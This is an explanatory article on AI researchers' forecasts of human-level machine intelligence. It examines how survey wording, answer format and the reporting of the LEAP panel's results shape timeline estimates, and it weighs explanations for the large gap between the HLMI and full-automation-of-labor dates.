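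There is no good reason to treat either 2040 or 2057 as researchers' real view of when HLMI will arrive. More generally, Grace and colleagues conclude that if seemingly unimportant changes to a question can move the answers this much, even the average answer to any one version may be a poor guide to what will happen.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

A 2023 study of existential risk by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect, which Grace and colleagues call "an extreme example". College graduates estimated the risk from AI in one of two ways, and the answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude.

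Respondents gave a percentage in one version of the question. In the other, they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) reports a median of 5% for the first version and 1 in 15 million for the second. Five percent is 1 in 20, so the first median is 750,000 times the second. The second version changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so the comparison cannot show which change had the effect.

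If AI researchers are equally sensitive, their estimates of extinction risk could be far too high. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace considers this unlikely. As far as Grace knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, and it may not carry over to people with a strong quantitative education. Even if it did, someone would still have to show that the "1 in X" answers were more reliable.

Grace also doubts that "5%" is just a clumsy way of expressing a tiny probability. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001%, but who felt obliged to give a whole number, would naturally choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they had all meant something tiny. Finally, Grace argues that people who think about AI risk a lot should have come across comparisons with other rare events. If such comparisons reliably lowered estimates, these respondents would give lower numbers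 than the rest, but their numbers are similar or slightly higher. This argument is suggestive at best, since people who find a risk alarming are also more likely to spend time thinking about it.

The experiment matters less for forecasts of when HLMI and FAOL will arrive, because replacing one small probability with another barely changes the mean. If everyone who gave FAOL a chance of 2% or less within 20 years had meant one in a million, the mean probability for that date would fall by at most one percentage point. The effect would be serious only if the new form also changed the answers of people who had said 10% or 30%.

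### A share of the panel, reported as a probability

Reports sometimes fail to preserve the form of answer that the questionnaire asked for. This happened with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described the first results from the panel's 339 experts. One question set out three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. The first version of the paper, published in November 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario, and a 28% chance that it would most closely match the slow one.

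LEAP panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made by then. The 23% was therefore a forecast of a share of votes, not the probability that a scenario would occur.

Bouchard noticed the problem and compared it to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The volcanologists will nearly all agree, so a sensible answer is close to 0% or 100% and doesn't give the forecaster's probability of an eruption. titotal (2025) worked through the difference in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* and discussed it with the institute.

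A numerical example makes the difference clear. Imagine a panelist who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, this panelist expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, 20% will choose it anyway, because people judge progress differently. The average share over both possibilities is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The institute scores answers by squared error, so this panelist's best answer is 36%. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. Neither answer is the 23% chance that the panelist gives to rapid progress.

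The same calculation works in reverse. Let *s* be the share that someone predicts, *a* the share they would expect if progress were rapid and *b* the share they would expect if it were not. Their probability of rapid progress is then

*p* = (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

The table applies this formula to a predicted share of 23%.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress is not rapid | Implied probability of rapid progress |
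|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |

The published sentence was therefore right only for panelists who expected the panel to be unanimous and correct, or whose expected errors cancelled out. LEAP did not ask for *a* or *b*, so nobody can recover the probabilities from the answers.

By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected both the paper and its online announcement. In the corrected text, the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This description matches the question, but it is still unclear which question people thought they were answering. The scenarios and instructions ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one forecaster later admitted misunderstanding it. titotal concluded that many others probably had too.

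The institute chose this unusual design because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make a plain probability hard to score, whereas anyone can count votes. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, also argued that asking about the whole panel reduces the influence of a stubborn individual who would choose "rapid" whatever happened. Karger added that this error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence behind it. titotal accepted that the rest of the report could stand, but recommended asking for people's own probabilities as well as for something that can be scored.

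Later surveys have separated the two. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used very similar scenarios and asked respondents for their own probability of each. The average economist gave 61.4% to moderate and rapid progress together. In LEAP, the average expert predicted that 72% of the panel would choose one of those two, but the surveys involved different people at different times, so the 11-point difference does not measure the effect of the form. In spring 2026, LEAP panelists instead gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). That answer is a probability, but it is still about the panel's verdict.

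The mistaken version is still circulating despite the correction. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the "23% chance" in a blog post in December, and a copy of the November paper is still online. Anyone who sees the figure should check it against the question in the paper's appendix, because the error was in the summary.

### Offering only three scenarios

Bouchard originally objected to the choice of scenarios because even the slow one involved considerable progress. In that scenario, by the end of 2030, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. A panelist who expected AI to stagnate had no matching scenario. Bouchard worried that presenting this much progress as the minimum would anchor people's answers, pulling them towards the numbers or descriptions in front of them.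 AI systems now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so that part of the scenario no longer looks ambitious, but this doesn't settle whether the scenarios influenced people's answers in 2025.

Connacher Murphy, the paper's first author, replied in a personal capacity that panelists only had to predict which scenario people would choose as the *best* match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Murphy thought the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. Murphy added that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long question, that tired respondents give worse answers, and that other LEAP questions allowed for very low levels of progress. Murphy also pointed out that some people held the opposite view to Bouchard's and thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. However, Murphy agreed that the report should have included the words "best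 matching" when it presented the results.

The reply addresses the complaint that the question left out some futures, but not anchoring, which can affect even people who understand a question. Another commenter, Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that the results were reassuring. The slow scenario had received only 28%, so most respondents did not seem to regard it as a very high bar. Bouchard answered that responses to one version of a question cannot show whether its wording biased them. If the slow scenario had received 95%, someone could just as easily have argued that respondents had not been swayed by the framing.

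Bouchard is right about this. Without the FAOL arm, no one could have told from the HLMI answers that asking about occupations would produce a date 69 years later. To test the LEAP scenarios, researchers would need to give a second, randomly chosen group a version in which the slowest scenario described almost no progress beyond 2025. Murphy wrote that LEAP was already running experiments on framing and would publish the results.

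## Testing the explanations for the gap

Nobody, including the survey's organizers, knows why researchers put FAOL so much later than HLMI. In 2016 AI Impacts thought it had the answer, and wrote that asking people about specific jobs "massively changes" their forecasts. But in the preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote that they "do not know what accounts for this gap" and suggested several possible causes: disruption to science, the effect of thinking through specific jobs, physical work, and confusion between feasibility and adoption. In the 2025 article they still do not know, and they no longer mention physical work or confusion between feasibility and adoption.

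The published data can narrow the list, because some of the explanations require respondents to hold beliefs that their other answers contradict.

### The two question blocks side by side

The table compares the two blocks as they appear in AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire. AI Impacts gives the same assumption and dates for the HLMI question in its 2023 results.

| | HLMI block | FAOL block |
|---|---|---|
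| What machines must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Standard | Better and more cheaply than human workers | The same |
| State of the technology | HLMI "existing" | Machines "could be built" |
| Jobs or tasks where being human is itself an advantage | Ignore that aspect | Ignore that aspect |
| Instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption | Once | Twice |
| Assumption about science | No "major negative disruption" | None |
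| Forecasts made earlier in the block | None | Truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher, and an occupation of the respondent's choice |
| Labels in the fixed-probabilities form | 10%, 50%, 90% | Small, even and high chance |
| Latest date in the fixed-years form | 40 years | 50 years |

Several of these differences cannot explain the gap. Asking when machines "could be built" sets a slightly lower bar than asking when they will exist, so it should make FAOL forecasts earlier. A second reminder about feasibility should do the same. The 50-year date appeared only in the fixed-years form, and the labels "small", "even" and "high" only in the fixed-probabilities form, but respondents to each form put FAOL far later than HLMI.

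The table has no narrow tasks in the HLMI column, although each respondent in 2023 also gave forecasts for four of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. In the 2022 questionnaire, HLMI is in part one of seven and the narrow tasks are in part five, so the tasks are unlikely to have given HLMI respondents their idea of what "every task" meant. The 2016 survey, which already showed the gap, had roughly the same order, according to Grace and colleagues. The 2023 survey reused most of the earlier questions and probably their order, but an argument that depends on this needs checking against the 2023 questionnaire.

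If the order was the same, the two groups had very different preparation. HLMI respondents went straight to the question about every task, while FAOL respondents made fifteen forecasts, three for each of five occupations, before they reached the question about all occupations.

### Forecasts for single jobs and tasks

The answers about individual jobs and tasks are the best available evidence on what caused the gap. The next table shows the 2016 medians that AI Impacts published for the half of the sample that answered in years.

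| 2016 survey, median years until | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| FAOL | 50 | 90 | 200 |
| Occupation chosen as among the last | 50 | 100 | 200 |

The gap appears before the question about all occupations. Respondents expected to wait 50 years for an even chance that machines could do one job, AI researcher, and 40 years for an even chance that they could do every task. The next increase in the expected wait, from AI researcher to the occupation that respondents chose themselves, is larger.

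The 2023 survey produced a similar order. The years in this table come from aggregate forecasts, so they are not directly comparable with the 2016 medians.

| 2023 survey | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Replicate a machine learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write the paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 |
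| HLMI | 24 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |
| Surgeon | More than 27 |
| AI researcher | Later than surgeon |
| FAOL | 93 |

Respondents expected surgeons and AI researchers to become automatable later than any of the 39 tasks. Part of this difference may come from the definitions. Grace and colleagues counted a narrow task as feasible if a top, well-funded lab could get a machine to do it within a year. They counted an occupation as automatable only when machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, which is harder. HLMI has the same standard as the occupations, though, so the easier standard for narrow tasks cannot explain why respondents expected HLMI before the automation of surgeons and AI researchers.

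### An allowance for wars and other disasters

FAOL respondents could allow for a war or pandemic that set science back by decades, while HLMI respondents had to assume that no such disaster would happen. If this difference caused the gap, one can calculate how likely FAOL respondents must have thought such a disaster was.

Let *D* be the chance of a major disruption by year *t*. HLMI would make every occupation automatable, so FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI arriving in an undisturbed world:

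P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ (1 − *D*) × P(HLMI by *t*, given no disruption)

In the raw 2023 answers that Adamczewski published, the mean chance within 10 years was 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL. Explaining that gap requires *D* to be at least 1 − 6.0/18.3, or 67%. The means for 20 years, 34.7% and 12.3%, require at least 65%. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats an average as one person's opinion. Even so, respondents would have to believe that a disaster was about twice as likely as not to seriously disrupt science by 2033.

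Their other answers make this hard to believe. The questions about single occupations didn't include the assumption either, and the median respondent in the fixed-years half still gave a 90% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073. The same group's median for 2043 was only 50%, so they expected much of the necessary progress to happen after the supposed disaster.

It is also unclear why so many respondents would have thought of disasters. Each respondent saw only one of the two blocks, so nobody answering about FAOL could notice that an assumption was missing. Some may have allowed for disruption anyway. That could have moved the FAOL date by a few years, but it cannot explain most of the gap.

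### Feasibility mistaken for adoption

The phrase "full automation of labor" suggests an economy in which nobody works, while "high-level machine intelligence" suggests a technology. Respondents might therefore have ignored the instruction and estimated when machines would actually replace people. Grace and colleagues wrote that this seemed possible from their experience testing the questions. People misread survey questions in this way often enough that a clear instruction doesn't rule it out.

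AI researcher had the latest date of the four named occupations in both 2016 and 2023. If respondents had been thinking about adoption, it should have had one of the earliest, because the employers build the technology themselves, have every reason to use it, and don't need patients or passengers to accept it. The latest dates should have gone to jobs where regulation, cost or public resistance would delay adoption. Replacing truck drivers would involve road safety law and a great many vehicles, but the 2023 forecast put a 50% chance on their work becoming automatable within about 12 years.

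The name of the milestone does not seem to explain much of the gap either. In 2016, respondents gave almost the same dates for FAOL as for the occupation they had chosen as one of the last to be automated. The question about that occupation used the words "fully automatable" and included its own reminder to consider feasibility. If the phrase "full automation of labor" had made respondents think about adoption instead, they should have given clearly later dates for FAOL than for that occupation.

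Some respondents may have thought about adoption throughout the block, even when they answered about single jobs, and the data can't rule this out. But adoption would have to come many decades after feasibility to explain the whole gap, and the order of the four occupations suggests that most respondents weren't thinking about adoption.

### Tasks as mental work

Many AI researchers work only with software, so they may think of a task as something done on a computer. A job is more likely to make them think of a person, who can also do physical work. Grace and colleagues also raised this possibility, based on their experience testing the questions. If this explanation is right, HLMI respondents left out physical work and FAOL respondents included it.

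Leaving out physical work would make the HLMI forecast earlier only if respondents expected physical work to take longest. Surgery fits this explanation, since it is largely manual and was forecast to come after HLMI in the 2023 survey, but little else does. The forecast for installing the wiring in a new home was 17 years, seven years before HLMI, and respondents expected machines to fold laundry and assemble LEGO within ten years.

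The jobs that people named as among the last to become automatable are stronger evidence. Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into standard occupational categories. The largest was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technicians (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). Some healthcare work is physical, but construction, repair and farming are not in the top five. The respondents who produced the late FAOL dates mostly had cognitive rather than manual work in mind.

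The forecasts for automating the job of AI researcher also count against this explanation. Someone who counted only mental work would still have to include everything an AI researcher does at a desk, so they should expect that job to become automatable no later than HLMI. Respondents in both surveys put it later. Reading "task" as purely mental work may have affected some answers, especially in comparisons with surgery, but it explains very little of the gap to 2116.

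### Tasks as narrow, well-specified problems

In AI research, a task is usually a defined problem with a way of measuring success, such as translating a sentence or labelling an image. The questionnaire uses the word in this sense in the phrases "AI tasks" and "the tasks studied in this area". A job includes many things that nobody would define this way. An AI researcher has to decide which question is worth a year's work, notice that a promising result comes from a bug, and calm down a collaborator. If HLMI respondents pictured only well-specified problems, they could reasonably expect machines to do all of these long before machines could do every job.

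The 2023 survey asked about both a job and one of its main tasks. Respondents gave a 50% chance that within 19 years AI could carry out a machine learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. For the job of AI researcher, the 50% point was more than 27 years away. The task description supplied the research question in one sentence, so the machine did not have to choose it, and choosing the question is the sort of work that a narrow reading of "task" leaves out. The comparison is imperfect because AI also had to do the job better and more cheaply than people, and some of the difference must come from that higher standard.

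The intended meaning was much broader. The definition of FAOL even calls an occupation "the task" when it says that machines could be built "to carry out the task" better and more cheaply. But that sentence appeared only in the FAOL block, so it could not have helped anyone answering about HLMI.

Unfamiliarity with English does not seem to explain the gap, which was large in 2016 both for respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Grace and colleagues reported aggregate forecasts of 30 years for HLMI and 104 for FAOL in the first group, and 74 and 169 in the second. These regional figures are rough because the whole survey had only 97 FAOL responses, but such large gaps in both groups make a misunderstanding confined to one region unlikely.

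The narrow reading explains why a single job could come after "every task". It explains the size of the gap less well, given the answers to another question in the same survey. Respondents had to assume that HLMI existed and estimate the chance that machines would become vastly better than humans "at all professions", meaning vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. In 2023 the median answer was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty.

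The typical respondent did not expect HLMI to immediately bring machines that far surpassed people in every profession, which fits the idea that tasks and jobs are different things. But the same respondent thought it more likely than not that this would happen within thirty years of HLMI. Being vastly better at all professions is, for most purposes, a harder milestone than FAOL, yet adding thirty years to the HLMI date gives 2077, which is 39 years before the FAOL date. This is only a rough guide, because one cannot strictly add a median waiting time to an aggregate forecast. It suggests that the narrow reading accounts for part of the gap, perhaps a large part, and that something else made the FAOL answers later still.

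The 2022 questionnaire offered a more direct test. Each block ended with an optional box for comments on how the respondent had interpreted the questions. The papers do not describe these comments. Even a few dozen comments about the word "task" would be better evidence than any comparison of dates.

### The jobs that respondents had just considered

FAOL respondents spent several minutes thinking about particular jobs before they considered all of them. Those jobs could have influenced the final answer by serving as examples of what "all occupations" covers. Or being asked to name one of the last occupations could have led them to look for exceptions, which HLMI respondents never had to do.

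These two accounts predict different dates. If respondents treated the four named jobs as typical examples, the FAOL date should be near the dates for those jobs. In 2016 the medians for those jobs ranged from 10 to 50 years, but the median for FAOL was 90 years. Respondents expected machines to manage two of the four jobs fairly soon, so those examples should have made FAOL seem closer.

The self-chosen occupation matches FAOL much better. In the 2016 table, its waiting times are 50, 100 and 200 years, compared with 50, 90 and 200 for FAOL. In the fixed-years half, the median chances within 50 years are also close, at 3.5% for the self-chosen occupation and 3% for FAOL.

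The two forecasts also moved together between 2022 and 2023. In the trimmed comparison that showed a 38-year fall in the wait for FAOL, Grace and colleagues found that the wait hardly changed for truck drivers and fell by about 3 years for retail salespeople, about 6 for surgeons, 22 for AI researchers and 32 for the last occupation. The confidence intervals for the larger figures are wide (5 to 59 years for the last occupation), but the fall for FAOL was clearly closer to those for the hardest jobs than to those for the ordinary ones.

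The match between the dates for the last occupation and for all occupations does not show that looking for an exception caused the late dates. All occupations become automatable when the last one does, so a consistent person would give about the same date for both, whether or not anyone had asked about the last one first. Measuring the effect of the earlier questions would require a group that answered the FAOL question without them, and no such group exists. AI Impacts' 2016 claim about specific jobs has the same weakness. The block with specific jobs also had a different definition and no assumption about disruption, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of including the jobs.

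Still, there is good reason to think the search matters, because people who do not look for the hardest cases can easily underestimate how demanding "every task" is. Suppose there were only ten tasks, each with a 90% chance of being feasible by a certain year. If the chances were independent, the chance that all ten were feasible would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The true figure would be higher, because a general advance in AI would help with many tasks at once, which makes the chances closely related. But someone who thinks of a few typical tasks and answers 90% has still estimated the chance for a typical task rather than for all of them. The FAOL block made this mistake harder to make by asking for one of the last occupations, while the HLMI block did nothing to prevent it.

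If this is right, the lack of any similar preparation may have made the HLMI dates too early by the respondents' own standards. The usual question of what made the FAOL dates so late would then be slightly misleading.

The search for exceptions cannot explain the whole gap. Respondents gave a date for AI researchers before they had to name one of the last occupations, and that date was already later than the date for HLMI. The narrow reading of "task" explains this first part of the gap more naturally. A search for exceptions would affect the second part, between AI researcher and FAOL.

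### No settled view

Another possible explanation is that most researchers had no definite opinion about when machines would be able to do everything, and made up an answer when surveyed. Small features of the question could then have large effects. The survey gives this some support. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI or something similar would arrive, and changing only the form of the answer doubled the forecast wait for HLMI.

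People who answered the same questions also show signs of inconsistency. In the 2016 regional forecasts, respondents from Asia gave FAOL an even chance of happening within 104 years, but gave the automation of AI researchers an even chance only within 109. Full automation includes AI researchers' jobs, so it cannot come first. The five-year difference is small enough to come from curve fitting or skipped questions, so it is weak evidence of inconsistency.

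On the other hand, the results are too regular to come from people with no opinions at all. The forecast date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, and in all three surveys respondents from Asia expected HLMI earlier than those from North America did. Adamczewski also found two clusters in the FAOL forecasts that look more like two competing views of the future than guesswork, although curve fitting contributed to the clustering.

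More importantly, uncertainty alone would make both dates unreliable, but it would not put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI three times in a row. Something in the question blocks must have pushed the answers apart, which would have been easier if respondents held their opinions loosely. The most plausible explanation is therefore a combination: many HLMI respondents thought of "tasks" as fairly narrow problems and didn't look for the hardest ones, while FAOL respondents thought about whole jobs and had to look for one that would be especially difficult for machines. This explanation is inferred from indirect evidence, and nobody has tested it.

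### HLMI and the Millennium Prize problems

In the 2023 forecasts, HLMI oddly comes before one of the tasks on the survey's own list, even though HLMI covers every task. The aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2047, but a 50% chance of AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem in 2050. The question gave the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven famous mathematical problems, as an example.

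This is weaker evidence than it first appears that respondents did not take the word "every" seriously, because most of the people who forecast HLMI never saw the mathematics question. About 250 people answered each narrow task question. If AI Impacts assigned the tasks independently of the milestones, roughly 150 of the 1,714 HLMI respondents also forecast the mathematical problem, and the other nine in ten had no reason to think about it.

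Chance could easily have put the two milestones in the wrong order, because three years is a small difference for a question of this kind. For the task of proving publishable theorems, the confidence interval for the change between 2022 and 2023 ran from about seven years earlier to about seven years later. A large reversal would be puzzling, since random assignment means that the two groups should still hold similar views on average.

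HLMI also does not strictly require machines to solve the Millennium Prize problems. Machines only have to beat human workers, and in 2023 nobody knew whether human mathematicians could solve the problems that were still open. If people cannot solve a problem, a machine can be better than they are without solving it. A respondent could therefore consistently expect HLMI in 2047 and a solution a few years later.

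This explanation does not work for surgeons and AI researchers. People already do both jobs, so machines that can do every task better than people must also be able to do these. Forecasts that put HLMI before the automation of these two jobs are therefore better evidence of a problem with the questions than the more striking comparison with the Millennium Prize.

### A test on the existing data

Grace and colleagues have released the anonymized answers and the full questionnaire, so anyone can look for further evidence. Each respondent received four narrow tasks at random, so some got hard sets, which included proving publishable theorems or solving a Millennium Prize problem, and others got easy ones, such as writing high school essays and simple Python programs. An analyst could rate each set's difficulty by other respondents' forecasts for its hardest task, then compare the HLMI dates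 of people with hard and easy sets. If people use examples to decide what "every task" covers, those with harder sets should give later dates.

The test works only if respondents saw the tasks before they gave a date for HLMI. In 2016 and 2022 they saw the tasks afterwards, so the tasks cannot have affected their answers. Any difference in those years should be due to chance, so an analyst could use them to check that the method does not produce false results. The first step is to check the question order in 2023, because if HLMI came first in that survey too, the narrow tasks cannot explain the HLMI dates and the test is unnecessary.

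Nobody seems to have published the result of such a test, and Grace and colleagues do not report one. They also do not report a simpler check that would work regardless of question order. An analyst could take the roughly 150 people who probably forecast both HLMI and the long-standing mathematical problem, and count how many predicted that HLMI would come first. The same count is possible for every other task on the list, most of which people can certainly do. If many respondents predicted HLMI before one of these tasks, that would show that the inconsistency exists in individual forecasts, not just in group averages, and that those respondents had not treated HLMI as covering every task.

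The data are less useful for the FAOL side. Everyone in that group saw the same four occupations, so there are no harder and easier sets to compare. The fifth occupation varied, but respondents chose it themselves, and people who expect slow progress may think of harder jobs. It would take a new experiment to separate the effect of the question from respondents' opinions.

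## Telling a difference of meaning from a difference of prediction

The survey shows that the gap between 2047 and 2116 does not come from two camps of AI researchers, one expecting machines to outperform people at everything by the middle of this century and the other expecting it in the next. That would be an empirical disagreement, in which people understand a question alike but expect different events. The survey does not establish that researchers have a definitional disagreement instead, in which they expect the same events but define their terms differently.

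### Why the gap does not come from two camps

AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so if 40% of researchers expected fast progress and 60% expected slow progress, the group answering each question would have about the same split. This disagreement would spread out the answers within each group without moving the groups' medians apart.

Chance can upset this balance only slightly. The median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years among the 875 respondents who gave years for HLMI, and 70 years among the roughly 390 who gave years for FAOL. That gap is more than fifteen times its standard error, the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. Skipped questions can't explain the gap either. Even if a tenth of the FAOL respondents had skipped the question and all of them would have given waits below the median, including their answers would lower the median only from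 70 years to about 60.

The regional difference in forecasts may reflect a real difference in what researchers expect, because nobody assigned them at random to study in Asia or North America. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analyzed a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. When the statistical model included only personal characteristics, people who had been undergraduates in Asia gave forecasts 49% shorter than those who had been undergraduates in North America. When the model also included features of the survey, the only statistically significant predictor was the form of the answer. People who had to name years gave forecasts 57% shorter than people who had to give percentages.

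The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates also comes from which questions each group was asked. If the organizers had swapped the two groups' questions, the published dates would have been about the same. So it is wrong to write that some researchers expect human-level AI in 2047 and others in 2116.

Random assignment shows the effect on the group but not on each person. Seeing the FAOL block instead might have made everyone's predicted wait 3.5 times as long, or it might have made some people's much longer and left other people's the same. There is some evidence that people reacted differently. The 85th percentile is about 7 times the 15th for HLMI and 10 times for FAOL, and these ratios would have been equal if the FAOL block had multiplied everyone's wait by the same number.

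### Three ways to read the gap

The gap is between answers to two differently worded questions. People disagree when they give different answers to the same question, so the gap alone does not show a disagreement about definitions. It has at least three possible interpretations.

One explanation is that the two questions are about different events. A researcher might expect machines to master every well-specified problem within 20 years and every job within 70. If all researchers thought this way, the two dates would not conflict. The definitions make this explanation harder to accept, since they seem to imply that FAOL arrives no later than HLMI. For it to hold, many respondents must have understood at least one of the questions differently from the people who wrote it, for example by taking "task" narrowly.

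Another reading is that both questions describe the same event and researchers' judgment of its date is unstable. Neither year would then be what researchers really think. Adamczewski raises this possibility in a footnote about a chart of the range of expert opinion, noting that part of the range comes from sensitivity to wording, so a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that experts disagree.

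"Undefined" and "unstable" suggest different problems. An opinion is undefined if the researcher has never settled what would count as reaching the milestone, so there is no answer until someone specifies it. It is unstable if the milestone is clear but the answer changes with how the question is presented. Adamczewski calls the point "rather philosophical" and turns to how to present the results. The point also matters in practice, because a better definition of the milestone could fix an undefined opinion but not an unstable one.

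The only evidence from asking the same people twice comes from Zhang and colleagues. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey and could match answers from 49 of them, who had seen the HLMI question in the same form both times. The group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant in so small a sample. Some of the change may also have come from people changing their minds over the three years. This is little evidence about individuals, because their forecasts can change while the group's stays the same. But the group's forecast moved by only 14 years when the question stayed the same, whereas the two questions in the 2016 survey produced dates 75 years apart.

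The remaining possibility is that people who saw the *same* question understood it differently. This is definitional disagreement in the strict sense, and it is hidden in the spread of answers within one arm. For example, 100 researchers might all expect machines to master every well-specified problem in 15 years and every job in 70. Asked about FAOL, they would all answer 70 years. Asked about HLMI, 60 might take "task" to mean a well-specified problem and answer 15 years, while the other 40 count a whole job as a task and answer 70. An analyst would find a 55-year gap between the medians for the two questions and a deep split over HLMI, although all 100 expect the same future.

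Something similar can happen even with a short definition. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* asked about machines that could do "most human professions" as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not tell what a "typical human" was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have explained "most" as well, since it could mean most professions or the professions that most working people do. If ten of a country's 100 professions employed 80% of its workforce, a machine that could do only those ten would meet the second definition but not the first. Two experts could therefore agree about what machines will be able to do and when, but give different dates because they read "most" differently.

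There is weak evidence that mixed readings of "task" are not the main source of disagreement about HLMI. If the word divided respondents more than "occupation" did, the HLMI answers would probably be more spread out than the FAOL answers, and might form two clusters. The HLMI answers are slightly less spread out relative to their median, and Adamczewski found two clusters only for FAOL. But a wide distribution could easily hide a modest mixture of readings, and some of the spread in the FAOL answers may come from people who were thinking about adoption.

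### How much people disagree within each arm

When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results, it noted separately that the two questions "got very different answers" and that "individuals disagreed a lot". The answers to the fixed-probabilities questions let us compare the sizes of these two differences.

Statisticians usually measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Here a few enormous answers would dominate the variance, as they do the mean, so the usual solution is to take logarithms of the answers first. The gap between 10 and 20 years then counts the same as the gap between 50 and 100.

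The calculation below assumes that the answers are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. In a normal distribution, the 15th and 85th percentiles are 2.073 standard deviations apart, so dividing the distance between them by 2.073 gives the standard deviation, and squaring that gives the variance.

| Wait for a 50% chance | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 15th percentile | 7 years | 20 years |
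| Median | 20 years | 70 years |
| 85th percentile | 50 years | 200 years |
| Logarithm (base 10) of the 15th percentile | 0.845 | 1.301 |
| Logarithm of the median | 1.301 | 1.845 |
| Logarithm of the 85th percentile | 1.699 | 2.301 |
| Standard deviation of the logarithms | 0.412 | 0.482 |
| Variance of the logarithms | 0.170 | 0.233 |

If the two questions have equal weight, the variance *within* the arms is the average of the two variances:

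(0.170 + 0.233) / 2 = 0.201

The variance *between* the arms comes from the distance between the medians. Each median is half that distance from the overall center, so

((1.845 − 1.301) / 2)² = 0.272² = 0.074

The total is 0.201 + 0.074 = 0.275, and the share due to the gap is 0.074 / 0.275, or 27%. The other 73% is variation among people who answered the same question. Under the same assumptions, a randomly chosen HLMI respondent would give a longer wait than a randomly chosen FAOL respondent about one time in five.

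The share is approximate, but moderate changes to the assumptions don't change it much. Weighting each question by the number of people who answered it gives a share of 25%. The lognormal assumption fits the middle of the distribution fairly well, implying medians of 19 and 63 years when the actual medians were 20 and 70, but it fits the extremes badly. The mean wait for FAOL, about 784,000 years, suggests that about three people answered "never". Including three such answers as 100 million years, the value the organizers substituted for "never", would reduce the share to about 20%.

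The fixed-years answers allow a rough check. When the same method is applied directly to the percentages people gave for 20 years, the gap between the arms accounts for about 15% of the variance. A normal distribution fits these answers poorly because so many are at or near zero, but the check also suggests that most of the variation is within the arms.

It would be a mistake to call all of that variation empirical disagreement. If its sources are independent of one another, it has three parts:

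variance within an arm = different expectations + different readings + noise

Researchers' forecasts can differ because they interpret the question differently, because they make different predictions, or because of noise. Noise is anything that would make the same person answer differently next week, such as haste, rounding or a passing mood. With only one answer per person, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from each source.

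Respondents may not know how far apart they are. Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and only 10% "a lot". Yet about 30% of the people who gave years for HLMI put it at most 7 years away or at least 50, while the median was 20. People may have different ideas of what "a lot" means, but the mismatch suggests that researchers seldom compare their forecasts. If so, they have also had few chances to discover that they were using "task" differently.

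### How far definitions explain disagreement

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that ambiguous definitions drive "some, but not all" disagreement about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. They attribute this part of the disagreement to forecasters often having different stages in mind. One may be predicting when a capable system first exists, another when businesses widely use it, and another when it visibly changes the economy. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

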